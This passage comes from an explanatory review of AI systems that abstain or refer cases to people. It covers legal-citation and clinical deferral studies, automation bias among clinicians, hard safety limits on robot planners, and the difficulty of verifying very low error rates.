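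Coverage was also uneven across diseases. Appendicitis accounted for 130 of the 269 retained cases, and the system got all 130 right. It retained only 35% of cases across the other 11 diseases combined.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on 5,314 questions about which holding an American court cited a case for. In 1,670 of them, none of the listed holdings was correct. On a held-out set of 3,720 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. Accepting its answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed cut that to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was listed rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

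This exchange is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review. Wrong citations easily meet that threshold, since courts have fined lawyers for them. When Demir treated a wrong citation as ten times as bad as a review, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of all questions to a person and kept wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no measurement of the true ratio, and the scoring assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

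The Capital One system answers questions from customer-support staff. It displayed 70.1% of its answers, and 95% of those were right, so staff saw a wrong answer to about 3.5 of every 100 questions. Huang and colleagues say they can't share details of the dataset, which makes the result hard to check. How much harm comes from hiding the other 29.9% of answers depends on how quickly staff can find them in a collection of 8,500 documents.

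### What happens after a referral?

Researchers often assume that people decide the cases an AI refers to them as well as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They first worked alone. Then half saw all of an AI model's predictions, and the other half saw the correct predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

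| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The gap in overall accuracy between the first and last rows could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues used the answer key to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real gate, which would let some wrong predictions through, would probably do worse.

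The rise was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had. That comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that training might help. A clearer message might also help, such as "Not assessed: please check for pneumonia."

*Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* reports that one model reached 100% accuracy by passing 53.6% of cases to human counsellors, on the explicit assumption that the counsellors are always right. If they are right 80% of the time, the combined accuracy of model and counsellors is about 89%.

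Sometimes it takes years to learn whether reviewers were right. In a national breast-screening programme, an AI system alerted radiologists to suspicious scans they might otherwise have passed as normal, and the radiologists rejected some of the alerts. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, only follow-up over two to three years will show whether they avoided needless alarms or missed cancers.

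### Hard limits

Under an expected-loss rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh a small chance of disaster, which is risky when that chance is a guess. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a fatal error loses 100,000, and the system estimates the probability of a fatal error as one in a million. The expected loss is 0.1, so the system answers. If the true probability is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 10, which exceeds the benefit of a right answer. Few test sets are large enough to distinguish these two probabilities.

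A hard limit blocks an action whatever its expected payoff. Derner tried one that blocked execution when the probability that an instruction was unsafe exceeded a threshold. The threshold was chosen to let through at most 2% of the unsafe instructions in the fitting data. The limit raised CATWAY's average loss by at most 0.004 per instruction. That increase is small enough to make the limit worth having, although CATWAY executed no unsafe instructions in these tests even without it.

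Neither this kind of limit nor the rule it backs up will stop a dangerous instruction if the model gives it only a 0.001 chance of being unsafe. Bao and colleagues showed that confidence can be misleading when the evidence is. When they replaced the decisive test results in their records with normal findings, the system appropriately kept only 4.2% of its diagnoses. But about 16% of those were wrong, compared with 1.5% on the true records.

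Limits based on observable facts don't depend on the model's confidence. A system could be barred from giving a child's dose without knowing the child's weight, or a robot arm from moving fast when someone is within reach. Such rules cover only the dangers someone foresaw. Derner added a checker that refused any plan that broke a numerical safety limit or used a skill the robot didn't have. With the checker, the robot planner executed three unsafe instructions, the same number as without it.

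Hard limits can also block useful answers. A ban on discussing overdoses would prevent some dangerous answers, but it would also block the advice to call an ambulance. For emergencies, it may be better to require the system to give the urgent instruction, even if it abstains on everything else. Once the limits have ruled out some replies, the system can choose the one with the lowest expected loss from the rest.

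### Error rates too low to measure

A limit on the rate of serious errors is hard to verify. Each of CATWAY's six set-ups had no failures on 142 unsafe instructions, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.1% at 95% confidence. The results can't be pooled into a sample of 852 because all six set-ups faced the same instructions. Showing that a set-up's failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unsafe instructions without a failure.

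Wu and colleagues argue that reviewing a sample of answers can't reliably find rare, severe errors, so they had physicians write 1,000 variants of their 100 cases, changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants. Tests like these find weaknesses faster than random sampling, but they don't show how often the weaknesses will matter in use. An evaluator also learns less from ten versions of one case than from ten different patients.

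Protection is easier to test in stages. Suppose a system lets through one dangerous dose in 100 answers, and a pharmacist who checks every dose misses one dangerous dose in 20. Together they let through one in 2,000. Verifying that combined rate directly would take about 6,000 answers without a failure, while verifying each stage separately would take about 300 answers with no dangerous dose and 60 planted errors, all of which the pharmacist catches. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the pharmacist catches the system's own errors as reliably as the planted ones, and stays as alert after months of almost always correct answers.
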